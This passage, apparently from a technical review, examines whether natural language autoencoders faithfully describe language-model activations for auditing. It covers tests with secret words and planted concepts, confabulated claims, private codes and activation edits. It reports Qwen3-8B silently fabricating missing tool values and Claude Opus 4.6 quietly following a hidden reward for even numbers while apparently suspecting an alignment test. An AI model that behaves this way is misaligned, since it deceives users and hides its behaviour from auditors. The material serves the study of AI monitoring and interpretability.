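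The NLA in this test started from ordinary Qwen3-8B, which contained no information about which word each copy was hiding. If its descriptions point to the secret word more often than chance, the verbalizer's own weights can't be the reason. The auditing experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 lacked this safeguard, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model. But a secret word is probably easier to find than a hidden aim, because these copies had learned to build whole conversations around one word, while a hidden aim may affect only a few answers.

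### Evaluations with known answers

The five tests in the original NLA paper are less informative about where the words come from. In one of them, the target model sees about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the test checks whether the NLA's descriptions show which. Bazzani and Mossing point out that this is a fact about the text. A good score shows that the activation and the description preserved the information, but anyone could have worked it out from the transcript. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 also improved only slightly on the classification test during training, which suggests that it already had most of the ability it needed for that test when training began.

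Bazzani and Mossing's tests of latent knowledge come closer to separating the activation from the text. They chose three facts about writers that could help a model predict text but that an assistant doesn't usually learn to state:

| Fact | Texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the writer | 901 blog posts | Three age groups |
| Period of the prose | 996 book excerpts from 1700 to 1920 | Three periods |
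| Writer's first language | 849 essays in English | Nine languages |

They removed texts that gave the answer away. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, once with the text and once with NLA descriptions of activations from the text. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. If the descriptions were a poor copy of the text, we'd expect the model to be less accurate with them.

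The researchers point out that Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it had only the text. So the text contained the information, but Qwen3-8B didn't use it when answering questions. The descriptions show that Qwen3-8B represents more about a writer than its answers include. They are less useful for learning about the writer, since a better reader could get that information from the essay.

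The comparison also favoured the descriptions somewhat. For each text, Qwen3-8B received 32 to 64 descriptions, eight for each of four to eight activations. The verbalizer had also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on style and genre more readily than an ordinary chat model does. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would use a copy of Qwen3-8B that had trained on the same summaries but described the text instead of the activation. If that copy did as well as the verbalizer, the advantage would come from learning to describe rather than from access to the activations.

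The test with misleading hints is about the model's behaviour rather than its input. Qwen3-8B answers 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Sometimes the model picks the marked wrong option but would have answered correctly without the mark, so the hint influenced it. At other times it gives the same wrong answer with or without the mark. Bazzani and Mossing collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and asked Claude to distinguish the two kinds using the NLA's description of the last black square.

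Because every prompt has the same pattern of squares, a description of the pattern can't separate the two groups. The answer depends on what the model would have done in a different situation, and it's not clear that an activation contains that information. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

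The third test covers silent fabrication, in which a model invents missing information without admitting it. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up an identifier or checking a status, that were impossible because required information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably fabricated the missing value silently. Claude then checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions of that value indicated that it was made up. Some did so clearly, with phrases like "mock license records". Claude found such signs in only about 1% of cases on transcripts without fabrication, so the verbalizer wasn't describing every value as fake.

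This doesn't settle whether the model knew that it was making things up. A careful reader could tell from the transcript that the tool had failed and that the value had no source, and the activation could contain the same information without the model treating its answer as false. Under either explanation, the test is still useful for monitoring because it can flag invented results. Results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

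They also had Qwen3-8B solve 4,913 mathematics problems without writing out its steps. For each problem, they sampled five descriptions of the activation just before the answer and checked whether any of them named a plausible method. This test is weaker evidence of where the words come from, because someone who knows the problem can often name a plausible method without knowing how the model solved it. The verbalizer may have done the same from traces of the problem in the activation.

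### When training favours the prompt

Bazzani and Mossing averaged their scores over twelve runs. After the early gains, which took about 100 steps, secret words and planted concepts kept getting easier to recover for most of the time up to step 500. Scores for hints and bloggers' ages stayed flat over that period, while scores for mathematical methods and the period of a book fell, even as reconstruction kept improving.

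The researchers think the flat scores may mean that the activations contain little more of that information. To them, the rising scores suggest that training rewards reporting the information, but the verbalizer takes a while to learn to do it. They suspect the other scores fall because the information doesn't help much with reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with something that does, such as the wording of the prompt.

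One experimental version received the activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The researchers then trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the version with 12 positions reached about 0.8, so copying the end of the prompt would be enough to get most of the reconstruction score. The copying didn't seem to harm the test results, apart from slower early progress on secret words, but a high FVE from such a version would be weak evidence that its descriptions captured anything beyond the text.

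The recommended version makes three changes. It reads several layers at once, receives a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier positions, and goes through a short final stage of training for accuracy. The average mainly helped with identifying a book's period, which makes sense if clues to the period are spread over a whole passage. Together the changes improved most scores, but not those for hints or bloggers' ages.

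The accuracy stage lasts 50 steps. Claude sees the text up to the relevant token and four possible continuations, and gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. Training then adds β(s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, with β small enough that this term accounts for about half of the variation in reward. Claims about the model's internal state don't affect the score, because Claude can't check them.

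The stage made claims about the text more accurate but made the NLA less likely to name planted concepts. The paper doesn't explain the drop. It may occur because a planted concept looks like an error to a judge shown only the text. Training on that judge's scores could teach a verbalizer to leave out anything the text doesn't support, including the concepts an auditor would most want to know about. When the researchers applied the accuracy reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they had become vague. For example, one called a text an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

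### Answering from a reconstruction of the prompt

Li and colleagues make the strongest case that decoded answers may reflect only the prompt. Their text-only model matched the better of two decoding methods. One could reply that the decoding method was never given the text, so its answers must have come from the activations. Their next experiment tests how strong that reply is.

They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1, using 8.8 million web passages unrelated to the test questions. They then gave the reconstructed text, which could contain mistakes, to an ordinary Llama model with no access to the activations, and asked it the same questions about currencies, athletes and companies.

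When the reconstruction used the activations at every position, the ordinary model averaged 64% over the six kinds of fact, again the same as the decoding method. It did better at naming the country a food comes from and worse on athletes' sports and positions. Reconstructions from a single activation were much poorer, and the results were well below those from the original text, though still about as good as the second decoding method's on half of the tasks.

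This result shows that the decoding methods could work by reconstructing the prompt, but it doesn't prove that they do, and a test like this can't settle the question. The method that scored 64% also receives the activations at every position, which together contain nearly all of the text. An NLA receives only one activation and can't recover a long prompt in full, so the result applies less directly to its descriptions. It applies most to the parts that describe what a single activation does preserve, such as the topic and the last few words.

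### Facts that only one of the models knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented the people in PersonaQA, giving each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They trained only the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. If the describing model then answers correctly, the information should have come from the target's activations.

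The dataset has three versions. In the first, the details fit stereotypes about the person's name, so someone who knows nothing about the people can still make good guesses. The second shuffles the details, and the third uses invented names for the details too. The results below are for countries:

| Version | Text-only model | Patchscopes (no training) | Latent Interpretation Tuning (trained on questions) |
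|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Details shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Details invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling the details lowered the describing model's score from 72% to 3%, so it had apparently been inferring countries from names. It also read activations from a target trained on the shuffled details, and its answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which supports this inference.

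Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They taught the invented details to the describing model and had it read the activations of an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered them. A faithful method should score zero here, because the activations don't contain the details. The two methods scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the kind of detail. These scores are about the same as when both models knew the details, which suggests that what the target model knew made hardly any difference. Averaged over the six kinds of detail, the trained method scored about 24% when the target knew them and 27% when it didn't.

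There are reasons for caution about the zeros. To name an invented country, a describing model would have to spell out a word it had never seen from an activation alone, which is hard. The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are ordinary words, but the information may have been hard to find there too. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple probe trained on the activations averaged only about 25%, while guessing would score at least 10%. The describing model may therefore have failed partly because the activations didn't contain the details in a readable form at the layers tested. All of the experiments also used models with about eight billion parameters.

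Later work partly changes this picture. Both methods in the study answer questions such as "What country is this person from?", which encourage guessing, whereas an NLA is not given a question. The results with secret words and planted concepts also show that a describing model can name something it could not have known otherwise, at least when the concept is familiar and the target model represents it strongly. But none of these studies shows an NLA reading out a new fact that only the target model had learned, such as an invented person's favourite food. That would be harder than recognising "moon" in an activation, because the NLA would have to recover a new connection between a name and a dish.

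Another way to limit the influence of the describing model is to constrain the model that checks it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experimental tool, the oracle lens, that writes short phrases about an activation. As in an NLA, a second model turns the phrases back into numbers. But this second model finishes its training before the first one starts to practise, so it can't adapt to false phrases. The researchers suspect that this makes false statements less likely. The drawback is a much poorer reconstruction, which explains 31% of the variation on a rescaled measure that isn't directly comparable to the FVE of an NLA.

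### Words left over from the warm start

An NLA's words may also come from Claude, the model that wrote its warm-start summaries. If Claude had a habit of calling every text suspicious, training would probably remove it, as it removed the fixed sentence about Carthage and the love of the city woven into the summaries. Habits that depend on the text are more likely to last. If Claude tends to write "secrecy" whenever a text mentions a locked door, the word carries information about the activation, and the reconstructor can learn to use it. A reading of "secrecy" could therefore come from an association of Claude's that the target model doesn't share.

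### Three controls for a reading

Suppose an NLA's description of the activation at a comma mentions elephants. The first control is to give a reader model only the prompt up to that comma and have it write the same kind of description, preferably after training on the same summaries. If the reader mentions elephants just as often, the NLA's description has added nothing to the prompt. Using a copy of the target model as the reader tests whether the target would have reported the same thing when asked, while using a stronger model tests whether anyone could have seen it in the text. The two tests can give different answers, as the essays by language learners illustrate.

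The second control keeps the verbalizer and its instructions the same but gives it an activation from a different text. If elephants appear in 35 of 100 descriptions of the real activation and in 30 of 100 descriptions of mismatched ones, the word comes mostly from the verbalizer. If the numbers are 80 and 2, it depends on the activation. The mismatched activations should come from the same layer and a similar position, and from texts that differ mainly in the property being tested. For example, to check a reading of "secrecy" in a model that used a forbidden macro, a researcher could use activations from runs in which the model followed the rule. Activations from recipes would be too easy to distinguish from the real one. Bazzani and Mossing's false-alarm rate of about 1% on transcripts without fabrication is a similar control.

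A word can pass both of these controls and still come from the describing model. The reward-model biases in the auditing experiment may be an example. Nothing in a recipe request suggests them, and a mismatched activation from a tax form presumably wouldn't produce them, but the describing model could have produced them from its own weights.

To rule out the describing model as the source of the words, researchers need a fact that it could get only from the activations. They can plant one by training only the target model on it or by injecting a concept. Li and colleagues suggest looking for questions that the two models already answer differently. If the describing model switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. In a real audit, nobody knows the hidden fact in advance, but an auditor can use an NLA made for a version of the model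 from before the suspect training stage. Existing NLAs often work on lightly modified models, so this may take little extra work. However, if the later training taught the model a new idea, the older verbalizer may be unable to describe it, so the idea's absence from the descriptions would be weak evidence that it is absent from the model.

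## Whether the individual claims in a description are true

A description can include a word that comes from the activation and still make a false claim. For example, a description of an activation from a page about a zoo might say that the elephants came from Kenya in 1962. The word "elephants" may depend on the activation, while the origin and date are invented. Nearly all the evidence on accuracy concerns claims about the input text, because researchers can check those claims against the text itself. Descriptions get most of these details wrong, and the reconstruction score poorly predicts which ones.

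### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in the descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6's NLA and sort them by how specific they were. For a passage on Korean history, one claim gave a general theme, that the passage concerned records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim was that it mentioned a historical figure named Jungjong. The most specific claims were supposed quotations. Haiku was generally reliable as a judge but sometimes miscategorised claims.

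*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that claims about themes were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. So the rule to trust themes over details is sound, but by this measure more than a third of the claims about themes were also wrong. This NLA had an FVE of 0.61. Zhang and Turner's own small NLA had a higher FVE, 0.70, but made far fewer true claims.

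The warm start probably explains part of the gap between themes and details. Claude could see the passage when it wrote its summaries, and its instructions encouraged it to include specific examples from the text. The verbalizer learned to write in the same style from a single activation, which may not contain any names or quotations. It has to guess a name when the format calls for one that the activation doesn't contain.

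Some evidence suggests that the details are missing from the activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect accuracy), probes reading a single position scored about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for general meaning. Averaging activations over many positions raised the score for general meaning to as much as 50%. These are simple linear probes, so a verbalizer might find information that they miss, but the gap between specific facts and general meaning matches the pattern in the descriptions.

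*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such guesses. The source text said that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames end much like "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor even though they were false. That would explain why training doesn't remove them.

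The example also suggests why recurring claims are more often true. The verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so when the activation doesn't determine a name, it can write "Ellis" at one token and "Gellell" at the next. If the activations contain the name, it should write the same one repeatedly. Repetition is weaker evidence when one wrong guess is much more likely than the others, as the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is for any passage about Joseon records.

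### Does accuracy improve with training?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, although training might be expected to favour true claims because they contribute more to reconstruction on average. They took the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

Lek and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. The share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported by the source text rose by up to 11 percentage points during training. To measure this, they used a language model to split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. The model had to quote the text for any claim it marked as supported or contradicted, and it marked the rest as unsupported.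 The claims in descriptions from Zhang and Turner's normal NLA for Qwen2.5-7B also became less plausible during training.

The studies differ in so many ways that the cause of their disagreement is uncertain. Lek and colleagues used smaller models, limited descriptions to 150 tokens and had a Qwen model write the warm-start summaries. They also applied a strict standard, counting a sensible guess against a description if the text didn't state or imply it. Still, a flat rate in Claude's NLAs is no reason to expect a flat rate in other NLAs.

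The descriptions also became more useful during the same training. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model answered a question about one of the texts, such as "Who lent the book?", from a description alone. The researchers compared the probability it assigned to the correct answer when it had that text's description and when it had the other's. A description that mentioned only a loan of a book would have made no difference. At the start of reinforcement learning, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the other one. Within a few hundred training steps, it was three to eleven times as probable.

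Descriptions from the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released can also be good evidence about a text even though most of their claims are unreliable when read literally. Using the descriptions, a language model could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, but 76% to 93% of the claims about the text were contradicted or unsupported.

### Testing one claim at a time

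True claims matter more to reconstruction than false ones on average, so deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets gives some evidence of whether the claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this difference between true and false claims held over many transcripts but was noisy within any one of them, so they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. Deletion also shortens the description and may remove useful words along with the false ones.

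Dingeto's audit changes the claim instead of deleting it. A language model replaces one claim with a false alternative and leaves everything else alone, and the reconstructor then processes both versions. Dingeto measures how well each reconstruction matches the activation by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from unrelated texts, which shows how good a match chance alone would produce. The normalized score is

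r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The grounding of a claim c is the drop in this score after the change:

grounding(c) = r(original description) − r(description with c changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a description of a page about a zoo includes the claim that the zoo's oldest elephant is forty, and the floor is 0.40. With the original description, the cosine is 0.90, and the score is (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.833. Changing "forty" to "thirty" lowers the cosine to 0.89 and the score to 0.49 / 0.60 = 0.817. The drop of about 0.017 is below a threshold of 0.02, so the claim counts as ungrounded. It would count as grounded only if the cosine fell below 0.888. The elephant may well be forty, but the reconstruction score provides almost no evidence of it.

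Dingeto applied the audit to Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of web text. The descriptions reconstructed the activations well, with an average score of 0.84, but very few claims were grounded:

| Threshold for the drop | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

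The paper's main figure of about 2% uses the middle threshold, at which roughly 32 of the 1,517 claims counted as grounded. Lower thresholds would be hard to justify because changes that carried no grounding signal also sometimes moved the score by nearly 0.02.

A true claim counts as ungrounded if the reconstructor doesn't use it or if the rest of the description already provides the same information, so some of the 98% of claims that were ungrounded may be true. Dingeto also warns that the percentages of grounded claims are lower bounds, since the score isn't very sensitive. In one check, a similar method based on the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the audit missed three out of four grounded claims, only about 8% of claims would be grounded at the middle threshold.

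The result also depends on careful editing. The first language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid changes only 68.4% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote surrounding text. These extra changes worsened the reconstruction too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The model used for the final results made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto altered whole descriptions to find out what the score depends on. Paraphrasing kept 89% of the original score, removing function words such as "the" and "of" kept 85%, and masking the content words kept only 4%. The score therefore seems to depend on what the description is broadly about. This agrees with *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, where the score responded weakly to single false claims, and it adds some quantitative support for the argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders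 Identify Without Explaining*.

Reading a later layer would recover only a few of the missing details. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct answer was a single token and applied Qwen's output table to the activations to rank possible tokens. The correct answer was among the top 50 tokens in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1% near the end of the network.

### When false words carry information

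A claim can also be grounded but false. To study this case, Dingeto trained small models on 120,000 synthetic stories, so that the content of every activation would be known. Each story fills five slots in a fixed template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation after the first three slots but before the last two, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending.

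In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, juggles, and finally finds a bead. The NLA's description reconstructed the activation with a score of 0.94, yet only the name was right:

| Slot | Story | Description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
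| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

An auditor who kept only the grounded claims would keep three false ones and discard the only true one. The activity wasn't in the activation, so the word "paint" can't be a misreading of that activity. The reconstructor must have learned to use the word as a signal for something else.

Dingeto calls such words private codes, and they appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. The codes arose without any reward for hiding information, because the two halves of the NLA trained together and any regular link between a word and an activation lowers the error if both halves learn it.

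A second reconstructor can be used to detect the codes. Dingeto trained one that had never processed the first NLA's descriptions, so it couldn't have learned that "market" stood for something else. For this reconstructor, changing "market" to another wrong place should make little difference. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, which wouldn't have happened if the second reconstructor were simply worse. The result was almost the same when the second reconstructor had learned from descriptions with different sentence structures.

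Private codes can develop unusually easily in the stories because the vocabulary is tiny and the NLA names a value for every slot, even when the activation contains nothing about that slot. The words for those slots can then take on another use. A released NLA writes open-ended text, and Dingeto attributes its ungrounded claims to missing information rather than codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Denamganaï also found little sign of private codes when they paraphrased real descriptions.

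An independent reconstructor is a better test for a code than paraphrasing, because it never learned the code. Paraphrasing can miss a code if the synonyms it substitutes carry the same coded meaning. An independent reconstructor would still make any mistakes that both reconstructors learned from the same warm-start summaries.

### Rewarding true claims directly

Dingeto tried to increase the share of grounded claims by rewarding the Qwen NLA's verbalizer for them, using two training methods. Both methods raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims in a separate audit hardly changed, staying between 4.2% and 4.6% at the lowest threshold. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

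Selecting among descriptions didn't help much either. When a language model with access to the truth chose the best of five descriptions, the rate of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. If an NLA rarely produces an accurate description, all five may be inaccurate. Bazzani and Mossing developed extensions to NLAs that reduce the number of false claims.

### Descriptions of a range of activations

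Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must give a single best guess. A description usually fits many activations, and the best single guess depends only on their average. Two descriptions can therefore receive the same reward even if one rules out more than the other.

Their example has four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose that the real one is (1, 0) and the description is "horizontal". This is true and informative, because it excludes half of the possibilities. But the average of the two horizontal activations is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. When activations and guesses all have length 1, the lowest average squared error that any guess can achieve is

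2 − 2 × (length of the average activation)

which is 2 with or without the description. For instance, if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0) after "horizontal", its error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half. With no description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, and the average is again 2. Standard NLA training has no reason to prefer "horizontal" to an empty description.

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The noisy copy is

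x = a·h + b·ε

where h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set the mixture. The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise, as the models behind many image generators do. A description now helps if it rules out activations that the noisy copy leaves open.

In the example, suppose the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.50) after rescaling, with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each direction. It is almost as close to (0, 1) as to the real activation, (1, 0). Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), a compromise between the two, with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to about 0.01. The verbalizer can now be rewarded for this true statement, which earned no reward before.

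The full reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

R = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ is the logarithm of a²/b², which runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). Up to a term that doesn't depend on the description, R is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the activation given the description. Over the whole range of λ, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, as we'd expect from a word that halves the number of possibilities.

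About 96% of the variation in reward between competing descriptions came from the middle of the noise range, where λ is between −4 and 4. If there is hardly any noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description, and if there is only noise, the task goes back to guessing the average.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models. They counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition:

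| Target model | Contradicted or unsupported claims, standard → Flow-NLA | Share of text in such claims, standard → Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard → Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 54.7% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 44.2% → 33.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 41.5% → 38.9% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful as the standard version's. Scores for identifying properties of the text, choosing its continuation and predicting whether the model would answer or refuse all differed by no more than four percentage points.

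This is an improvement, but most of the claims are still contradicted or unsupported. Flow-NLA's error rates late in training are near or slightly below those after the warm start, so it mainly prevents the deterioration that standard training causes. The theory shows that the new reward can favour more informative descriptions, but it doesn't explain why their claims should be truer, because a false word can also be informative, as "paint" was in the synthetic stories. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. They also relied on automatic judges, and technical differences between their runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

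### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During training, simple linear predictors read one of the model's layers and try to recover content that the researcher has chosen, such as the place in a story. The model trains on the sum of two losses:

L = L_language + w × L_predictors

The first term is the usual next-token prediction error, and w weights the predictors' error. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. The correct answers come from the text and the predictors read the activation directly, so there is no intermediate description in which a private code could develop. To check that the model and the predictors hadn't merely adapted to each other, Dingeto measured readability with new probes trained afterwards.

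On the synthetic stories, RECAP worked almost perfectly. New probes recovered all of the chosen content, and NLAs trained on the resulting models described it correctly without private codes. In the story about Mia, the new description correctly mentioned the forest and the compass, and changing either one lowered the score by more than 0.3. RECAP increased the model's prediction error by 0.001 nats, which means its typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 0.1%.

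Results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep track of which had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Claims in an NLA's descriptions that one of these words was present were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained without RECAP. The NLA also identified 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% without RECAP. Grounded but false words were still common.

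The probe was much more reliable than the description. It gave a true claim a higher score than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto therefore suggests using the description to propose claims and the probe to check them. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaced a true word with whichever false one lowered the reconstruction score least. The adversary avoided about 87% of the usual drop in the score, but the probe still ranked true claims above the false ones 95% of the time. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance on these replacements.

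For 64 words, the model's loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by roughly 1%. Dingeto couldn't distinguish this increase from zero. For 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or 13% to 18%. When Dingeto continued training the model without the predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the predictors at every tenth step preserved most of the gain.

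RECAP and Flow-NLA suit different auditors. Flow-NLA works on a finished model and doesn't require anyone to choose content in advance, but it lowers the overall rate of false claims without showing which of the remaining ones are false. RECAP allows individual claims to be checked, but only by the developer and only for content on the list. For words that Dingeto had left off the list, the probe did no better than without RECAP. Limiting checks to listed content loses much of the appeal of an NLA, which is that it can find things nobody thought to look for.

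Each item on the list also needs correct labels. Anyone can label whether "elephants" appeared in the last 64 tokens, but not whether "secrecy" is present as a plan to conceal something, because the text doesn't record what the model intends. Researchers could train a model on staged examples of concealment, but they would then have to show that the result carried over to unstaged concealment.

All tests of RECAP used synthetic stories or a model with 160 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest current models, and many of the results come from a single training run. These tests also show only what an activation contains. When Dingeto replaced the activation from which a probe could read the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A claim can therefore be true, grounded and checkable and still describe something the model hardly uses.

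## Whether the decoded concept causes the behaviour

A description of an activation can be accurate even if the activation has no effect on what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 ended its couplet with "rabbit", the description decoded at the preceding line break had already mentioned a rabbit. That activation may have caused the rhyme, or it may only have occurred alongside the actual cause. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

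Three claims about the rabbit are easy to run together, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Supporting result in the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | Decode the activation or train a probe on it | The description mentions a rabbit |
| The concept is sufficient to change the behaviour | Add a concept to the activation | The line ends with the added word |
| The concept is necessary for the behaviour | Remove the concept and leave the rest alone | The line stops ending with "rabbit" |

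A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. Steering a model's activations towards the concept of love will probably make it write about love, whether or not that concept played any part in its ordinary replies. If a model stores its planned rhyme in two places, removing one copy may not change the output, because either copy is enough to produce the rhyme.

### The edit test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn a description into an experiment by editing it:

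1. Decode an activation h to get a description d.
2. Replace the words for one concept with words for another. Call the result d′.
3. Run the reconstructor R on both versions and subtract: Δ = R(d′) − R(d).
4. Rescale Δ and add it to the activation at the same layer and token:

   h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

5. Let the target model continue, and compare the output with what it writes when nobody interferes.

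The double bars stand for length. Dividing Δ by its length keeps only its direction, and α sets how long the added vector is compared with the activation. At α = 0.5, it is half as long. The reconstructor is far from perfect, but subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error they share, so Δ mostly reflects the changed words.

The toy model from earlier shows what the strength α does. Its activation (2.6, 1.8) contained three units of elephants and one of secrecy. Suppose we change "secrecy" to "love" in the description, and the reconstructor is perfect. It returns (2.6, 1.8) for the original description and (2.8, 2.4) for the edited one, so Δ is (0.2, 0.6). Δ has a length of about 0.63, which is a fifth of the activation's length of about 3.16, so α = 0.2 adds exactly Δ.

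At α = 0.5, we add two and a half times as much and get (3.1, 3.3). This equals three units of elephants, 2.5 of love and minus 1.5 of secrecy, which is well beyond anything in the edited description. A result at high strength therefore shows what a strong push in that direction does, but not necessarily what the model would have done if the edited description had been true.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

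In the couplet experiment, the researchers edited the description at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They changed every element of the rabbit rhyme, so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". Then they added the resulting vector only at the line break.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 never ended the line with "rabbit". It most often ended with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half. Fewer than 80% of lines ended in one of these words because some were partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

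The timing of the edit is some evidence that the vector changed a plan. The vector was added at the line break, several words before the end of the line, and the model could still write a sensible line leading up to the mouse. But the edited description contained "mouse" and "house" many times, so the vector may simply make those words more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge for "mouse". Also, neither word rhymes with "grab it". If the edit had only changed which animal the model planned to use in a rhyming couplet, we might expect some attempt to keep the rhyme. Adding the same vector at a line break in ordinary prose would help to settle this. If mice appeared there too, the vector would be promoting the word regardless of any plan.

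The researchers also tried replacing the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the mouse description, scaled to the original activation's length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. They did the same on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the model's rhyme planning, and the model consistently produced "mouse". The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may preserve it poorly.

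The failure on Opus 4.6 suggests that the model didn't need the copy of the plan that was decoded at the line break. Replacement removes the original activation entirely, including whatever the verbalizer had described as a rabbit. Unless the reconstruction still contained traces of the rabbit, the model must have been able to get its rhyme from other layers or positions. In Haiku 3.5, the rest of the computation seems to rely on the chosen activation.

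### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". In a set-up that Nitishinskaya and Schoen introduced, a user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contains a short formula that rewards even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when the formula is absent, but nearly always gives an even one when it is present, and never mentions the reward. The reward does appear in the descriptions, which also suggest that the model suspects an alignment test and hasn't yet settled on odd or even.

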